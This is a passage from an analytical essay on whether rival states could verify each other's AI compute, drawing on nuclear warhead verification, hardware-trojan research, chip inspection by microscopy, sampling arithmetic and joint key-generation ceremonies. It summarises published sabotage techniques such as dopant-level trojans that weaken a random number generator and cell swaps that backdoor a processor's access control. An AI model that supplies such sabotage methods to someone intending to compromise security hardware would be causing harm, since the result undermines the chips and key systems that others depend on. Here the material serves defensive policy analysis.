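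Protecting the host's classified data and giving the inspector a result to trust are each manageable alone, but they conflict. The host could build the device and keep it locked away, but as Glaser told Princeton University (2019), "you can design a machine that always gives you a green light". If the inspector built it instead, the host would have reason to distrust it. The conflict is sharpest after the measurement, when the inspector would like to take the device apart to look for a hidden switch. By then it may contain classified data, so the host has good reason to refuse.

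The Trilateral Initiative was the most serious attempt by nuclear rivals to build equipment both could trust. Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) launched it in 1996 to work out how the agency could verify material that the two states had released from their weapons programmes (Shea, 2001, *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*). Kütt and Glaser describe a US prototype that measured six attributes with gamma-ray and neutron detectors, using four computers to collect the data and a fifth to combine them. The parties also drafted a model legal agreement.

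The two governments ended the initiative in 2002. VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* cites Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, as saying it had shown that inspectors could verify even classified material without seeing sensitive information. Russian and American laboratories continued the technical work and demonstrated another prototype in 2009, thirteen years after the initiative began.

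Kütt and Glaser are less positive than Rockwood. They count a system as successful only if the host would let it measure a classified object and the inspector would have high confidence in the result, and they write that no system has met both conditions. The two judgements are compatible because Rockwood's is mostly about protecting the host's secrets, while Kütt and Glaser also require that the inspector can rule out a hidden switch. The Trilateral Initiative seems to have made good progress on certification but much less on authentication.

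The UK-Norway Initiative, which began in 2007, had the advantage of being between allies. The UK, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, practised inspecting each other in exercises where they played invented countries and swapped roles. They also built an information barrier together. According to the UK government, they tested it on cobalt-60, a radioactive substitute for weapons material, so that both teams could discuss every technical problem freely. Kütt and Glaser report that the first device could confirm the presence of cobalt-60 and that a second could measure the ratio of two plutonium isotopes. Both sides published the circuit diagrams and software.

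In the 2010 exercise, Norwegian inspectors visited a British site. The host insisted on supplying and operating all the equipment, but agreed to random selection and a confirmatory inspection (UK government, 2012). If even an ally playing a role wouldn't let inspectors bring their own detectors, A is unlikely to let B install its own chips without similar controls.

### Duplicates and random choice

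Random selection tries to settle who gets to touch the equipment last, which both sides want. If the host has the last access, it can add a switch, and if the inspector has it, the inspector can add a recorder. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Both sides design the device together, with open software and full documentation.
2. The host examines several finished copies and certifies them all.
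3. The inspector picks one copy at random for the measurement and at least one other to take home and dismantle.
4. The copy that measured the warhead stays with the host.

In step 2, the host can't know which copy the inspector will dismantle, so rigging only some of them is risky. Inspectors can also buy parts anonymously from ordinary shops, so nobody knows which ones to tamper with.

This procedure establishes that the copies are alike, but not that they are trustworthy. If the flaw is in the shared design or in a component that every copy uses, the copy the inspector takes home will contain it, but the inspector may still not recognise it. The inspector also never examines the copy used for the measurement, so seals and guards have to protect that copy between selection and use. Researchers are still looking for ways to detect tampering without dismantling the equipment. LBNL's *Cybersecurity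 for Nuclear Arms Control Monitoring and Safeguards Projects* lists work, including a January 2026 paper, on differential fuzz testing, which feeds the same unusual inputs to different versions of a device and compares their behaviour. This kind of test could easily miss a switch that responds only to one secret signal.

### Processors too old to have been sabotaged

Most earlier teams had praised simplicity without achieving it; one successor to the US Trilateral prototype ran Windows XP. Kütt and Glaser built their barrier around an Apple IIe computer and its 6502 processor, a 1970s design with 4,237 transistors. They argue that the chip can be trusted because its capacity is so small that hiding a useful switch in its software would be extremely difficult, and because nobody making chips forty years ago would have planted a flaw to defeat a future warhead inspection. Hobbyists have also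 photographed the 6502 and rebuilt it transistor by transistor.

The device counts 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes, and sorts them into 12 energy bands. It then compares the count in each band, M, with the corresponding count in the template, T, by adding up (M − T)²/T across all the bands. A total above an agreed threshold means that the object doesn't match. Kütt and Glaser made 150 measurements of a cobalt-60 source and 150 of the same source with a little caesium-137 added, and the test clearly separated the two groups. The program takes up about 4,000 bytes. So the old processor is good enough for the job, although Kütt and Glaser never tried the device on a warhead.

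An old processor is not enough to make the prototype trustworthy. A factory still makes 6502s, and a host could put a modern chip in an old package. Kütt and Glaser propose checking the circuits with X-ray microscopy or confirming the age of the parts. The prototype also contains newer components, including a ready-made power supply and a converter that turns the detector's pulses into numbers. A rigged converter could send false readings to a processor that had not been tampered with.

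Kütt and Glaser wrote that after almost thirty years of research, nobody had produced a viable and widely accepted information barrier, and that it had proved "difficult to demonstrate that hidden switches and side channels do not exist". Writers on verification often make the broader claim that no accepted method can prove an electronic system free of vulnerabilities, but the origin of that wording is unclear. Acceptance depends on politics as well as engineering. No treaty has yet used measurements taken through an information barrier, so no government has had to decide whether the best available device was good enough. The record is strong evidence that the problem is hard, but weaker evidence that rivals who badly wanted an agreement would reject every solution.

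### Comparing two objects without recording either

Another weakness of template systems is that the template itself is secret. Glaser published the twelve numbers for a 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball, but noted that the equivalent numbers for a warhead would be highly sensitive. In 2014, Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid storing such numbers. It was based on zero-knowledge proofs, in which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

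The detectors are tubes of gel in which neutrons leave bubbles. Suppose a real warhead would add 400 bubbles to a particular tube. The host secretly puts 600 bubbles in the tube beforehand, so that a real warhead brings the total to 1,000, a number both sides agreed on in advance. The inspector sees 1,000 in every tube, apart from random variation, and learns nothing about the 400.

A host with a fake that adds only 300 bubbles could start with 700 to reach a total of 1,000. The test prevents this by requiring the host to prepare two sets of tubes that are supposed to be identical. The inspector chooses at random which set to use on the suspect object and which to use on a reference warhead that the inspector picked from a deployed missile. Half the time, the tube with 700 ends up at the real warhead and shows 1,100 instead of 1,000. Repeating the test makes the host's chance of escaping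 detection as small as the inspector likes.

Sandia's CONFIDANTE, which R&D World describes, likewise aims to confirm a warhead while protecting its design. In the bubble method, no electronic device holds the secret, so the host has much less to certify, and the inspector can check simple tubes more easily than a computer. The host still has to position a genuine warhead correctly, because otherwise the totals would differ from 1,000 and reveal something about its design. The reference warhead also has to be real, because two matching fakes would pass the test.

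### What carries over to AI chips

A and B could copy several of these methods directly, including sealing a device before it makes its keys and choosing at random which units to dismantle. The first difficulty is how much the equipment has to do.

Nvidia's H100 accelerator has 80 billion transistors, about 19 million times as many as a 6502. The root of trust can be far smaller, and even an 8-bit microcontroller like the one in the UK-Norway device can produce a modern digital signature within a few seconds. Monitoring the workload requires far more capacity. Kütt and Glaser's device can take in at most 20,000 one-byte readings a second, while a single 400-gigabit network link, a common speed in AI data centres, carries 2.5 million times as much data. A processor simple enough to examine completely could sign the reports, but it would have to rely on much more complex hardware to supply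 their contents.

A warhead detector also works for a few minutes and can then go back under joint guard. A monitor in A's data centre would have to run continuously for months or years in a building that A controls, giving A far more time to experiment on it.

Updates make this problem worse for accelerators, because each new version of the firmware would have to be certified and authenticated again. Kütt and Glaser's program, by contrast, does one fixed task, and they consider storing it on punched cards, which anyone can read.

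Arms control also moves too slowly to suit AI verification. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, calls for equipment that states could install within weeks or months, and describes proving that an advanced chip is free of sabotage as an unsolved problem. It therefore treats any chip that a state didn't make itself as "always untrusted, even if inspected". This is stricter than the approach of the nuclear engineers, who built duplicate units so that inspection could create some trust.

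A and B are better off in only one respect, which is that they have many more devices. Treaty prototypes were expensive and rare, so dismantling one was a sacrifice. A's data centre has ten thousand mass-produced accelerators, and B could pick a hundred of them for destructive inspection before they held any of A's models or data. A would lose 1% of its chips without exposing any secrets. But B would still have to know what sabotage looks like, and each chip has billions of transistors too small to see under an ordinary microscope.

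## Can rivals inspect a chip well enough to believe in it?

To recognise sabotage, B's inspectors need to compare the chip with a reference, most obviously a design that both states have studied and accepted. Suppose A and B start with the smallest useful target, a security chip that only stores keys, checks firmware and signs reports. They would have to follow the design from source code to finished silicon and satisfy themselves at each stage that nobody had changed it.

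A and B can probably check much of a chip's design, but checking the finished chips is much harder. Until the design reaches the factory, it is only data, so each side can copy the files and check them at home with its own tools, without trusting the other's work. The finished chips are physical objects, often in someone else's building, and the most detailed ways of inspecting a chip destroy it.

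### From source code to layout

Engineers write a chip's design as source code that describes how its circuits should behave. Aarne and Petrie name two open-source designs, OpenTitan and Caliptra, as promising starting points. OpenTitan is a complete security chip, while Caliptra is a block that AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia developed to go inside larger processors. Anyone can read the code, simulate it and look for flaws, so A's experts don't need permission from a firm in B. But publication only gives reviewers the chance to notice a flaw, and Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator widely suspected of containing a backdoor, was also a public standard.

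Formal verification goes further than reading or testing. Engineers state a property, such as "no instruction can copy the private key into ordinary memory", and a program tries to prove that it holds for every possible input. The proof covers only the stated property, so a trojan could leak the key through tiny differences in signature timing without violating the rule about memory. Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2026), in *ADVERSARIAL*, write that formal methods cannot establish that a chip is free of trojans, because the specification would have to capture everything the chip is allowed to do. *ATLAS* (2026) adds that security verification, unlike ordinary functional testing, has no standard set of rules to check against.

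AI tools are making such proofs easier to produce, but A and B would still have to decide what to prove. A joint audit has an advantage over a private one here because each state can add the properties it cares about without explaining why.

An audit of only part of a chip design can also leave open whether a flaw it finds is serious. Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, used an automated AI workflow to examine one module of NVDLA, an AI accelerator design that Nvidia has published. The module receives configuration requests and forwards them to the rest of the accelerator. Of 31 test requests, 30 reached the parts they were addressed to, and the other went to an unused address. The module never checked whether the sender had permission. This could be a serious vulnerability, or harmless if another circuit filters the requests first. Hasan and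 colleagues couldn't tell which, because they had deliberately looked at only one module.

Design software then turns the source code into a netlist, which lists the logic gates and the connections between them. Malicious software could add a few gates during this step. *Defense-in-Depth* (2019) describes the usual safeguard, a formal check that the netlist does the same thing as the source code. A and B could each write their own checker, and a tampered netlist would then have to pass both.

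This check doesn't help with parts that arrive without source code. Chip designers buy many ready-made blocks, some as finished layouts, and even an open security chip usually needs closed blocks for memory and analogue circuits. *Defense-in-Depth* notes that firms under time pressure may also outsource the physical layout and the test circuitry. Test circuitry is an especially good place to hide something in a root of trust, because it gives engineers access to the inside of the chip.

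Governments worry about these stages even when they are buying chips for themselves. In August 2026, the US National Security Agency published a catalogue of threats to custom chips. It has 18 categories, including design software and third-party blocks, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*. A rival of the United States would have to consider the NSA itself a threat, in addition to those in the catalogue.

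Software can also search a finished netlist for suspicious structures. Popryho and colleagues trained a model on the connections in a design and used it to rank the gates whose connections looked unusual. They tested it on designs with up to 9.87 million nodes, whereas modern chips can have tens of billions of gates. The method gives an engineer a list of places to check, so a clean result doesn't certify that the design is free of trojans. It also assumes that a trojan's connections will be unusual, and a patient attacker would try to make them look ordinary.

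### Should they audit an old design or make a new one?

Auditing an existing design looks cheaper and faster, but Aarne and Petrie doubt that most commercial designs would pass. Chip firms rush to beat their competitors, customers can't easily judge security, and the security features are often hard to separate from the rest of the manufacturer's product. An open-source design avoids much of this trouble, but it doesn't remove the fear that an original designer planted a flaw too subtle for later reviewers to find.

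The rivals could instead design the chip together and justify each choice against the alternatives. A strange constant or an unnecessary circuit would stand out because nobody could give a good reason for it. The history of DES, a US encryption standard from the 1970s, supports this. The NSA influenced its internal tables without explaining why, and outsiders suspected a backdoor for years. Around 1990, researchers discovered that the tables protected DES against an attack that was not public when IBM designed the cipher. An explanation at the start would have prevented much of the suspicion, though the NSA had reasons for keeping the attack secret.

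Joint design has weaknesses too. A clever engineer can give a plausible reason for a bad choice, and outsiders have not spent years trying to break a new chip. Aarne and Petrie suggest that existing firmware and processor logic may be good enough to adapt, because reviewers can verify them afterwards, while a tamper-resistant casing may need a new, joint design because it is harder to analyse mathematically. This seems sensible, and for the processor, A and B could start from something like OpenTitan and replace any feature that its designers couldn't justify to both sides.

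### Masks and manufacture

The last design file is the layout, a map of the shapes on each layer of the chip. The factory, or foundry, adjusts these shapes to suit its machines, then uses them to make masks, the stencils through which light prints the pattern onto silicon. So the masks don't exactly match the file that A and B approved. Inspectors could ask the foundry to explain every adjustment, but foundries closely guard the details of their processes.

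Some sabotage doesn't change the shapes of a chip's components. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2014), an extended version of their 2013 paper, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues altered only the dopants, the traces of other elements that make parts of the silicon conduct. Changing the dopants in a few transistors can fix a circuit's output at 0 or 1 while its wiring looks untouched. According to the 2013 paper, as quoted in Threatpost's *Researchers Develop Undetectable Hardware Trojans*, the method resists both fine-grained optical inspection and comparison with a "golden chip", one that inspectors already trust.

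They applied it to the design of the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Becker (2013) explains in a presentation that the generator's final stage encrypts a 128-bit counter, c, with a 128-bit key, k, both of which are supposed to be random. The trojan fixes k and all but n bits of c. The output still looks random because it is encrypted, but anyone who knows the fixed values has only 2^n possibilities to try. If n is 32, that is about 4.3 billion, which a computer can search easily.

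According to Infosecurity Magazine's *The Stealthy Hardware Trojan that Can Affect Intel Ivy Bridge Processors*, the altered generator passed the chip's built-in self-test and NIST's statistical tests for randomness. A root of trust with this flaw would still generate its own keys, as A and B wanted, but the saboteur could work them out. Becker and colleagues changed a design, not real Intel chips, and noted in 2014 that nobody had yet reported a hardware trojan in practice.

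### What can a microscope find?

The most thorough way to test whether a foundry followed the layout is to photograph the chip with an electron microscope and compare the images with the layout file. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tried this on four chips, with feature sizes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. The red team could not sabotage chips that already existed, so it made 40 small changes to the layout files instead. The blue team then had to find every place where a chip differed from its file.

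Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports that the inspection found 37 of the 40 changes, and that the three it missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip. It also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells, the small ready-made circuits, such as single logic gates, from which engineers assemble a chip. The researchers hoped machine learning would catch the changes they had missed.

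Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, used the same pictures to test whether better images would be enough. For each type of cell, they combined 50 examples to remove the noise and recorded where the vias were, the tiny vertical connections that appear as bright dots. They then compared cells of the same width that perform different functions, with a score of 1 meaning that the dots matched exactly.

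The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 for the three older chips and 0.5 for the 28-nanometre one. Five pairs of cells on the 28-nanometre chip scored 1, as did one pair each on the 40- and 90-nanometre chips. Most of the look-alike cells had opposite functions, and sharper pictures of the same kind would not tell them apart. For instance, some inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0, look the same in these pictures as buffers, which pass the 1 on unchanged.

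Dorschel and colleagues put a backdoor into the design of Ibex, an open-source processor core that OpenTitan also uses. The 28-nanometre version needed only two changes, each swapping an inverter for a buffer or the reverse, and the 65-nanometre version needed three swaps of a different kind. These changes made the circuit that controls access to privileged operations approve every request, which would have let any program on the chip read secret keys or bypass secure boot. The team did not manufacture the chip, and a simple test that attempted a forbidden operation would expose this backdoor. A backdoor triggered by a secret signal would be harder to catch, but would need more swaps.

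The team remedied this by redesigning the 28-nanometre version without the nine types of cell in the five identical pairs, which increased its area by only 0.013%. A saboteur could still insert one of the banned cells, but it would no longer look like any cell that belonged there. A and B could therefore make their chip easier to inspect by excluding those cells at the design stage. The new method also found every alteration in the 2023 experiment, including the three that the blue team had missed.

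These results assume a fairly weak attacker, such as a hacker who changes the layout file or a single foundry employee who swaps one library cell for another. Dorschel and colleagues exclude changes to the dopants and say that no practical defence exists against a foundry with unlimited freedom to cheat. Some microscopy can reveal dopants, but they expect that inspecting a whole chip this way would be costly and difficult. If A's government controls the foundry, B has to assume the stronger attacker. The experiments are more reassuring if the foundry is in a third country and the attacker is one corrupt employee.

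Other defences try to keep the foundry from understanding what it is making. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) describes logic encryption, in which the circuit works properly only after its owner loads a secret key into the finished chip. In split manufacturing, one foundry makes the transistors and another adds the upper layers of wiring. NYU Abu Dhabi's *Design-for-Trust Techniques* warns that the first foundry can often guess the missing wires by looking at which components sit close together. Both methods fit badly with an open design, because the foundry can look up what the circuit does.

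### Packaging and delivery

Another firm may cut up the silicon wafers, test the chips and seal them in packages. These tests can show that a chip works now, but not that it will keep working. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) considers a foundry or block supplier that makes an accelerator's arithmetic circuits wear out early, so that the chip passes its factory tests and starts making errors later.

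Someone could also replace a good chip with a bad one on the way to the data centre. In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, nacicankaya describes a scheme in which each firm that handles a chip signs the chip's identification number when passing it on. nacicankaya also urges the foundry TSMC to make any later edit to its archive of past chips detectable. Such records show who claims to have handled a particular number, but they don't prove that the chip now carrying it is the one that left the factory, unless something a forger can't copy ties the number to the chip.

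Once a chip is in its package, it is hard to check. Dorschel and colleagues note that X-ray methods can leave a chip intact, but so far they either need a particle accelerator as the light source or produce less detailed images. Electron microscopy usually destroys the chip. In practice, B cannot use a chip that it has examined in detail.

### Watching the factory

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Oxford, considers attacks from design through to manufacture and compares the available countermeasures. It concludes that no single technique gives enough protection, and recommends several layers of defence, with the strictest checks for the chips whose sabotage would do the most damage. Neutral authorities could do the checking, and privacy-preserving data sharing could help with the industry's secrecy.

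The experiments support the main conclusion, since each method misses something that another might catch. The proposal for neutral authorities needs more caution, because Crypto AG's customers also thought they were relying on a neutral country. An authority would be more convincing if A and B each had their own people inside it and could repeat its tests.

Aarne and Petrie describe what this might look like for guarantee processors, the security chips that would monitor accelerators:

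- Foundry machines would make only the agreed design unless an international representative authorised a change.
- Each major bloc would have someone on site, with cameras and strict control over who could enter.
- An organisation other than the manufacturer would test every chip, and chance would decide which laboratory received which chips.
- Inspectors would test a small random sample much more thoroughly and photograph some of those chips in detail.
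- Chips would travel in tamper-evident packaging, and each customer would receive a random assortment.

Random assignment makes it harder for a corrupt foundry to work with a corrupt laboratory, a kind of collusion that NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) examines. Aarne and Petrie would also pay outsiders, including intelligence agencies, to try to break the system. They think an attacker would find it extremely difficult to get even a few bad chips through. Nobody has run such a factory, though, and while they may be right about an outsider, a state that hosts the factory would have years to study the guards.

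### How much does sampling help?

The arithmetic for sampling falsified records also applies to chips. If a factory's output includes n compromised chips and inspectors select each chip with probability p, they select at least one compromised chip with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

With Aarne and Petrie's figures of n = 1,000 and p = 1/1,000, the probability that at least one is sampled is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63%. A footnote in their report mislabels this formula as the probability that none is sampled, which is 37%.

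Selecting a bad chip is not enough, because the inspectors also have to recognise the trojan. If they do so with probability d, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − pd)^n. With one chip in a thousand selected, the chance of catching the attacker is:

| Compromised chips | Imaging always finds the trojan | Finds it half the time | Finds it one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9% | 1.0% |
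| 1,000 | 63% | 39% | 9.5% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 92% | 39% |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they are based on each inspection being an independent chance to find the trojan. If the trojan swaps two cells that look identical under the microscope, inspectors will miss it in every chip, however many they destroy. If someone altered the masks so that every chip contains the trojan, any sample will include it, and detection depends only on whether inspectors can see it.

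If only one chip is bad, the chance of selecting it is p, so a 50% chance would mean destroying half the output. Random delivery helps more here. Suppose the factory makes a million chips and A's data centre receives ten thousand of them. If B has compromised one of the million, that chip has a 1% chance of ending up there. B would have to plant about 70 to have an even chance of getting at least one there. Random delivery protects A against theft, but it does little for B, because A can tamper with its own chips after they arrive.

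A and B could measure d instead of guessing it. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, an online proposal, suggests registering every chip in a batch, mixing in some deliberately altered ones, and shuffling them using a public source of random numbers. A sealed commitment would later prove which chips had been altered. If inspectors missed half of them, both governments would know how little to rely on a clean result, at least for that kind of alteration.

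The proposed inspection may destroy a chip's ability to prove its identity. If inspectors then claim to have found a trojan, the accused state can say that they doctored the chip or examined a different one. A and B would do better to photograph each sample together and each keep the raw images.

### Which chips could pass?

The best candidate is a small chip that does one fixed job. A and B could use an open design, leave out the look-alike cells and choose an old manufacturing process with large features. The 2023 team found every alteration in chips made at 40 nanometres and above. It raised about one false alarm for every 3,000 cells. At that rate, a chip with 100,000 cells would produce about 33 false alarms, which engineers could examine by hand, while a chip with a billion cells would produce more than 300,000.

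Older processes can also be more open. The American foundry SkyWater has published the cell library for its 130-nanometre process, so outsiders can see what each cell should look like. China might still object to an American foundry because it could change the dopants. But a small chip on an old process need not be especially fast, and it could be made in a third country with both sides watching. Inspection could give A and B fairly good reason to trust such a chip, though not proof. The chip would also be closer to the old processors that nuclear engineers chose for their simplicity.

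A security block inside an AI accelerator is a harder case, even if its own design is open. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that future accelerators include blocks, made from standard circuit components, that check signed licences. Auditors might be able to verify such a block, but they would also have to check every connection around it, because a hidden route elsewhere in the accelerator could bypass it. Caliptra has the same limitation. A block inside the accelerator also has to use the same advanced manufacturing process as the rest of the chip.

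No one has publicly shown how to inspect anything close to a whole leading accelerator. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors and is made on a process several generations newer than 28 nanometres, the smallest in these experiments. Dorschel and colleagues expect look-alike cells to become more common as features shrink, although they tested only four libraries. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* describes open hardware as still far behind the best closed designs. Manufacturers also release new accelerators every year or two, so an audit could easily take longer than the product's useful life.

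Even if the audit were technically possible, the maker would have strong reasons to refuse it. B's engineers would need the complete layout of A's best chip, the kind of knowledge US export controls are meant to keep from China. Ilhan and colleagues would reserve the strictest checks for the chips whose sabotage would matter most. AI accelerators rank near the top by that measure, but they are also the chips a rival is least able to inspect.

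## Can rivals create the root keys together?

Suppose A and B have inspected a small security chip and both accept it. Someone still has to make its keys, and a state that made them alone could forge reports or approve its own firmware, however honest the circuits were. The obvious answer is to make the keys together. How well that works depends on the secret:

- **One firmware signing key** can serve every chip, and each chip stores the public half.
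- **One endorsement key** can vouch for every chip, and only the verifiers need the public half.
- **Each chip's own secret** signs that chip's reports, so a million chips need a million of these.

A and B will rarely use the firmware signing key and the endorsement key, and can keep them on any machines they choose. But a chip's own secret must be stored inside the chip, which someone else may have made.

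### A random number that neither side can steer

A key starts as a random number. Commit-and-reveal lets two parties who distrust each other choose one together. Say they want four bits, and A picks 1011 while B picks 0110.

1. Each side adds some long random padding to its number and publishes a hash of the result. This is its commitment.
2. Once both hashes are public, each side reveals its number and padding, and the other checks them against the hash.
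3. They combine the numbers by writing 1 wherever the bits differ and 0 wherever they match, which gives 1101.

Neither side can change its number after seeing the other's, because the hash would no longer match. Without the padding, B could find A's number by hashing all sixteen possibilities. If B chose at random, the result is random even if A didn't.

Cankaya and colleagues use this method in their proposed network gateway. The gateway overwrites the packet fields that a sender can fill freely with jointly made random values, which neither side can use to smuggle out information. The two sides' devices prepare these values in bulk, so making them doesn't delay packets.

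The method has a loophole, because the side that reveals last learns the result before the other does. If A reveals last and dislikes 1101, it can blame a technical fault and ask for another round. The rules therefore have to treat a failure to reveal as a breach.

Commit-and-reveal works for values that everyone may know. The parties could have used it to generate the point Q in Dual_EC_DRBG by hashing their joint number to a point on the curve, and nobody would have known the secret number d. Commit-and-reveal doesn't work for a signing key, because after the reveal both sides know the whole number and either could sign alone.

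### A key that nobody holds

Distributed key generation solves this by giving each party a share of a key that never exists in one place. In the version below, any two of A, B and a third country, C, can sign. The numbers in the table are remainders after division by 11. Each state secretly picks a straight line and privately gives A the line's value at x = 1, B the value at x = 2 and C the value at x = 3.

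| Who picked the line | Secret line | Sent to A | Sent to B | Sent to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 + 2x | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| B | 5 + 4x | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 9 + 6x | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 7 + x | 8 | 9 | 10 |

Each state adds up its column to get its share, so A has 8, B has 9 and C has 10. The private key is 7, the value of the combined line at x = 0, but no state has calculated it. A state can't learn anything about the key from its share alone, because a line through a single point can cross x = 0 anywhere. Any two states could calculate the key by combining their shares, as A and B could with 2 × 8 − 9 = 7.

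The states also need a public key. Each one raises 2 to the power of its line's starting value, divides the result by 23 and publishes the remainder, which is 16 for A, 9 for B and 6 for C. Multiplying these three numbers and dividing by 23 leaves 13, the same remainder as 2^7. With realistic numbers, nobody could work back from the public key, here 13, to the private key, here 7.

A and B can sign without putting the key together. Suppose a message hashes to 4. A computes 4^8, which leaves 9, and B computes 4^9, which leaves 13. Anyone can then square A's result and divide it by B's, which combines the exponents as 2 × 8 − 9 = 7 and gives 8, the same result as 4^7. This is a threshold signature. The BLS scheme, named after Boneh, Lynn and Shacham, works in essentially this way on elliptic curves that let anyone check the result against the public key. Each message has only one valid BLS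 signature, so a signer can't hide bits in it as Simmons's silo sensor could.

A careless version of the protocol is easy to cheat. If C waits until A and B have published 16 and 9, it can publish 3 instead of 6. The public key becomes 18, which is 2^6, and C knows the whole private key. Crawford and Chadwick, in *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system*, cite a 1996 analysis that found a weakness of this kind in the threshold schemes of the time. The states can prevent this by committing to their numbers before publishing any of them. They can also check each share against the published values. C wouldn't know the starting value behind its 3, so it couldn't send out shares that match.

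Each rival can keep its share of the root key on a machine it built itself, which is the main attraction of this approach. A flaw in government A's machine exposes only A's share. But A and C can sign without B, so B still has to worry about C.

If the rule is only that A and B must both agree, it is easier for each to make an ordinary key at home and for the chip or the verifier to require both signatures. Distributed generation is worth the extra work when there are more holders, when any k of them should be enough to sign, or when the holders may change. In that last case, they can issue new shares without changing the public key.

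### The internet's root key

The best-known key ceremony protects the domain name system, which translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures to the system's answers, and the chain of keys behind those signatures starts from one root key. Computers that check the signatures store the public half of the root key in advance. An affiliate of ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names, manages the root key as part of a set of functions known as IANA.

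The operator keeps the private key at guarded sites in Virginia and California, in hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that sign without releasing the key. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* describes the outside volunteers who take part. Each site has seven cryptographic officers, who attend one or two ceremonies a year and hold the keys to deposit boxes containing smartcards. Seven other volunteers, the recovery key share holders, keep cards for restoring the root key from a backup after a catastrophe.

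Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), activating a module takes three of a site's seven officers, and rebuilding the key that encrypts the backups takes five of the seven recovery holders. The policy sets the same PIN, 11223344, for every smartcard and publishes it, so the protection comes from the safes, the locks and the number of people in the room.

At a typical ceremony, the module signs the working keys for the coming quarter while IANA broadcasts the event live. The materials published with IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026), held in Virginia on 12 November, include footage from three audit cameras, an annotated script, the signing logs, and the signing computer's operating system and a hash for verifying it. Anyone can see whether the officers followed the script, but nobody can observe what happens inside the module.

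Each module holds the whole root key, and the three cards only unlock the module. If the manufacturer had hidden a way to copy the key, observers at the ceremony would not be able to tell. Distributed key generation is better for rivals because no single machine holds enough of the key to reconstruct it.

Relying on one manufacturer has already caused a more ordinary problem. IANA learned in April 2023 that the maker of its modules was ending production. According to ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024), the modules couldn't export the key to another vendor's device, so replacing them required a new key. The operator had generated a successor key on the old modules that month and had to abandon it. It switched to modules from Thales and accepted a lower certification level, arguing that its response to a break-in would be the same at either level.

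IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* dates the new key to April 2024. The key appeared in the directory in January 2025 and took over signing on 11 October 2026. Four days later, ICANN announced that the change had gone to plan but that it was assessing reports that some systems were affected, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS.

So it took three and a half years to deal with one supplier's business decision. A and B could find it even harder to replace a firmware signing key, because computers that check DNSSEC can receive a new public key through a software update, while a chip may have the old one fused into its silicon. A and B would be wise to put spare public keys in the chips from the start.

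The DNSSEC key holders are volunteers from the technical community, not rival governments. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 21 active holders from 17 countries. Jiankang Yao, from China, is a recovery holder, and Dmitry Burkov, from Russia, was a cryptographic officer until 2023. A single recovery holder out of the seven can't restore the key alone or prevent the others from restoring it.

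ICANN's *IANA Naming Function Contract* (2016) required the operator to be wholly US-owned and to keep its primary operations and backup sites in the United States. US authorities could therefore seize the modules and the boxes of smartcards together. The foreign officers would make a seizure hard to hide, but they probably couldn't stop it. To prevent this, A and B would have to keep their shares in different countries, which is possible with distributed key generation but not with DNSSEC's arrangement.

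### Why Zcash needed only one honest participant

Zcash, a cryptocurrency that can hide how much money people send, relies on zero-knowledge proofs. These need public parameters calculated from a secret number, and anyone who knew that number could counterfeit coins. Zcash's ceremonies therefore had the unusual purpose of using the secret once and making sure nobody could ever recover it. Electric Coin Company's *The Design of the Ceremony* explains that Bitcoin's public transactions expose counterfeiting, whereas a system that hides amounts may not be able to detect it. Todd, who took part in a ceremony, calls the secret "toxic waste" in his talk *Cryptographic hocus-pocus meaning nothing*.

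A simplified version uses the same arithmetic as before. One participant picks 3 and publishes 2^3, which is 8. The next picks 5 and raises 8 to the fifth power, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 23. The last picks 6 and raises 16 to the sixth power, which leaves a remainder of 4. The secret behind that 4 is 3 × 5 × 6, and computing it this way requires all three numbers. If one participant destroys their number, the others will be missing a factor even if they pool everything they have.

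Large ceremonies are safer because each extra contributor raises the chance that at least one is honest, as NCC Group's *Security Considerations of zk-SNARK Parameter Multi-Party Computation* points out. If each of 50 contributors independently had a 10% chance of being honest, there would be a 99.5% chance of at least one honest contributor. For a later version of Zcash, nearly 200 people took part in the ceremony or helped to develop, coordinate and review it, according to Electric Coin Company's *Completion of the Sapling MPC*.

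Even honest participants can follow a flawed protocol. In February 2019, Zcash's developers disclosed a mistake in the mathematics behind the first ceremony. The participants had published some unnecessary values that could have let a reader counterfeit coins, even if everyone had destroyed their secrets. A and B would need to audit the protocol as carefully as the chip.

The one-honest-participant rule appeals to rivals because each needs to trust only itself. But a signing key must be kept for use, so every share remains a target for theft or coercion for years. The rule applies fully to such a key only if every holder must sign. If a smaller number can sign, that many dishonest holders can misuse the key together.

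### Keys that states already share

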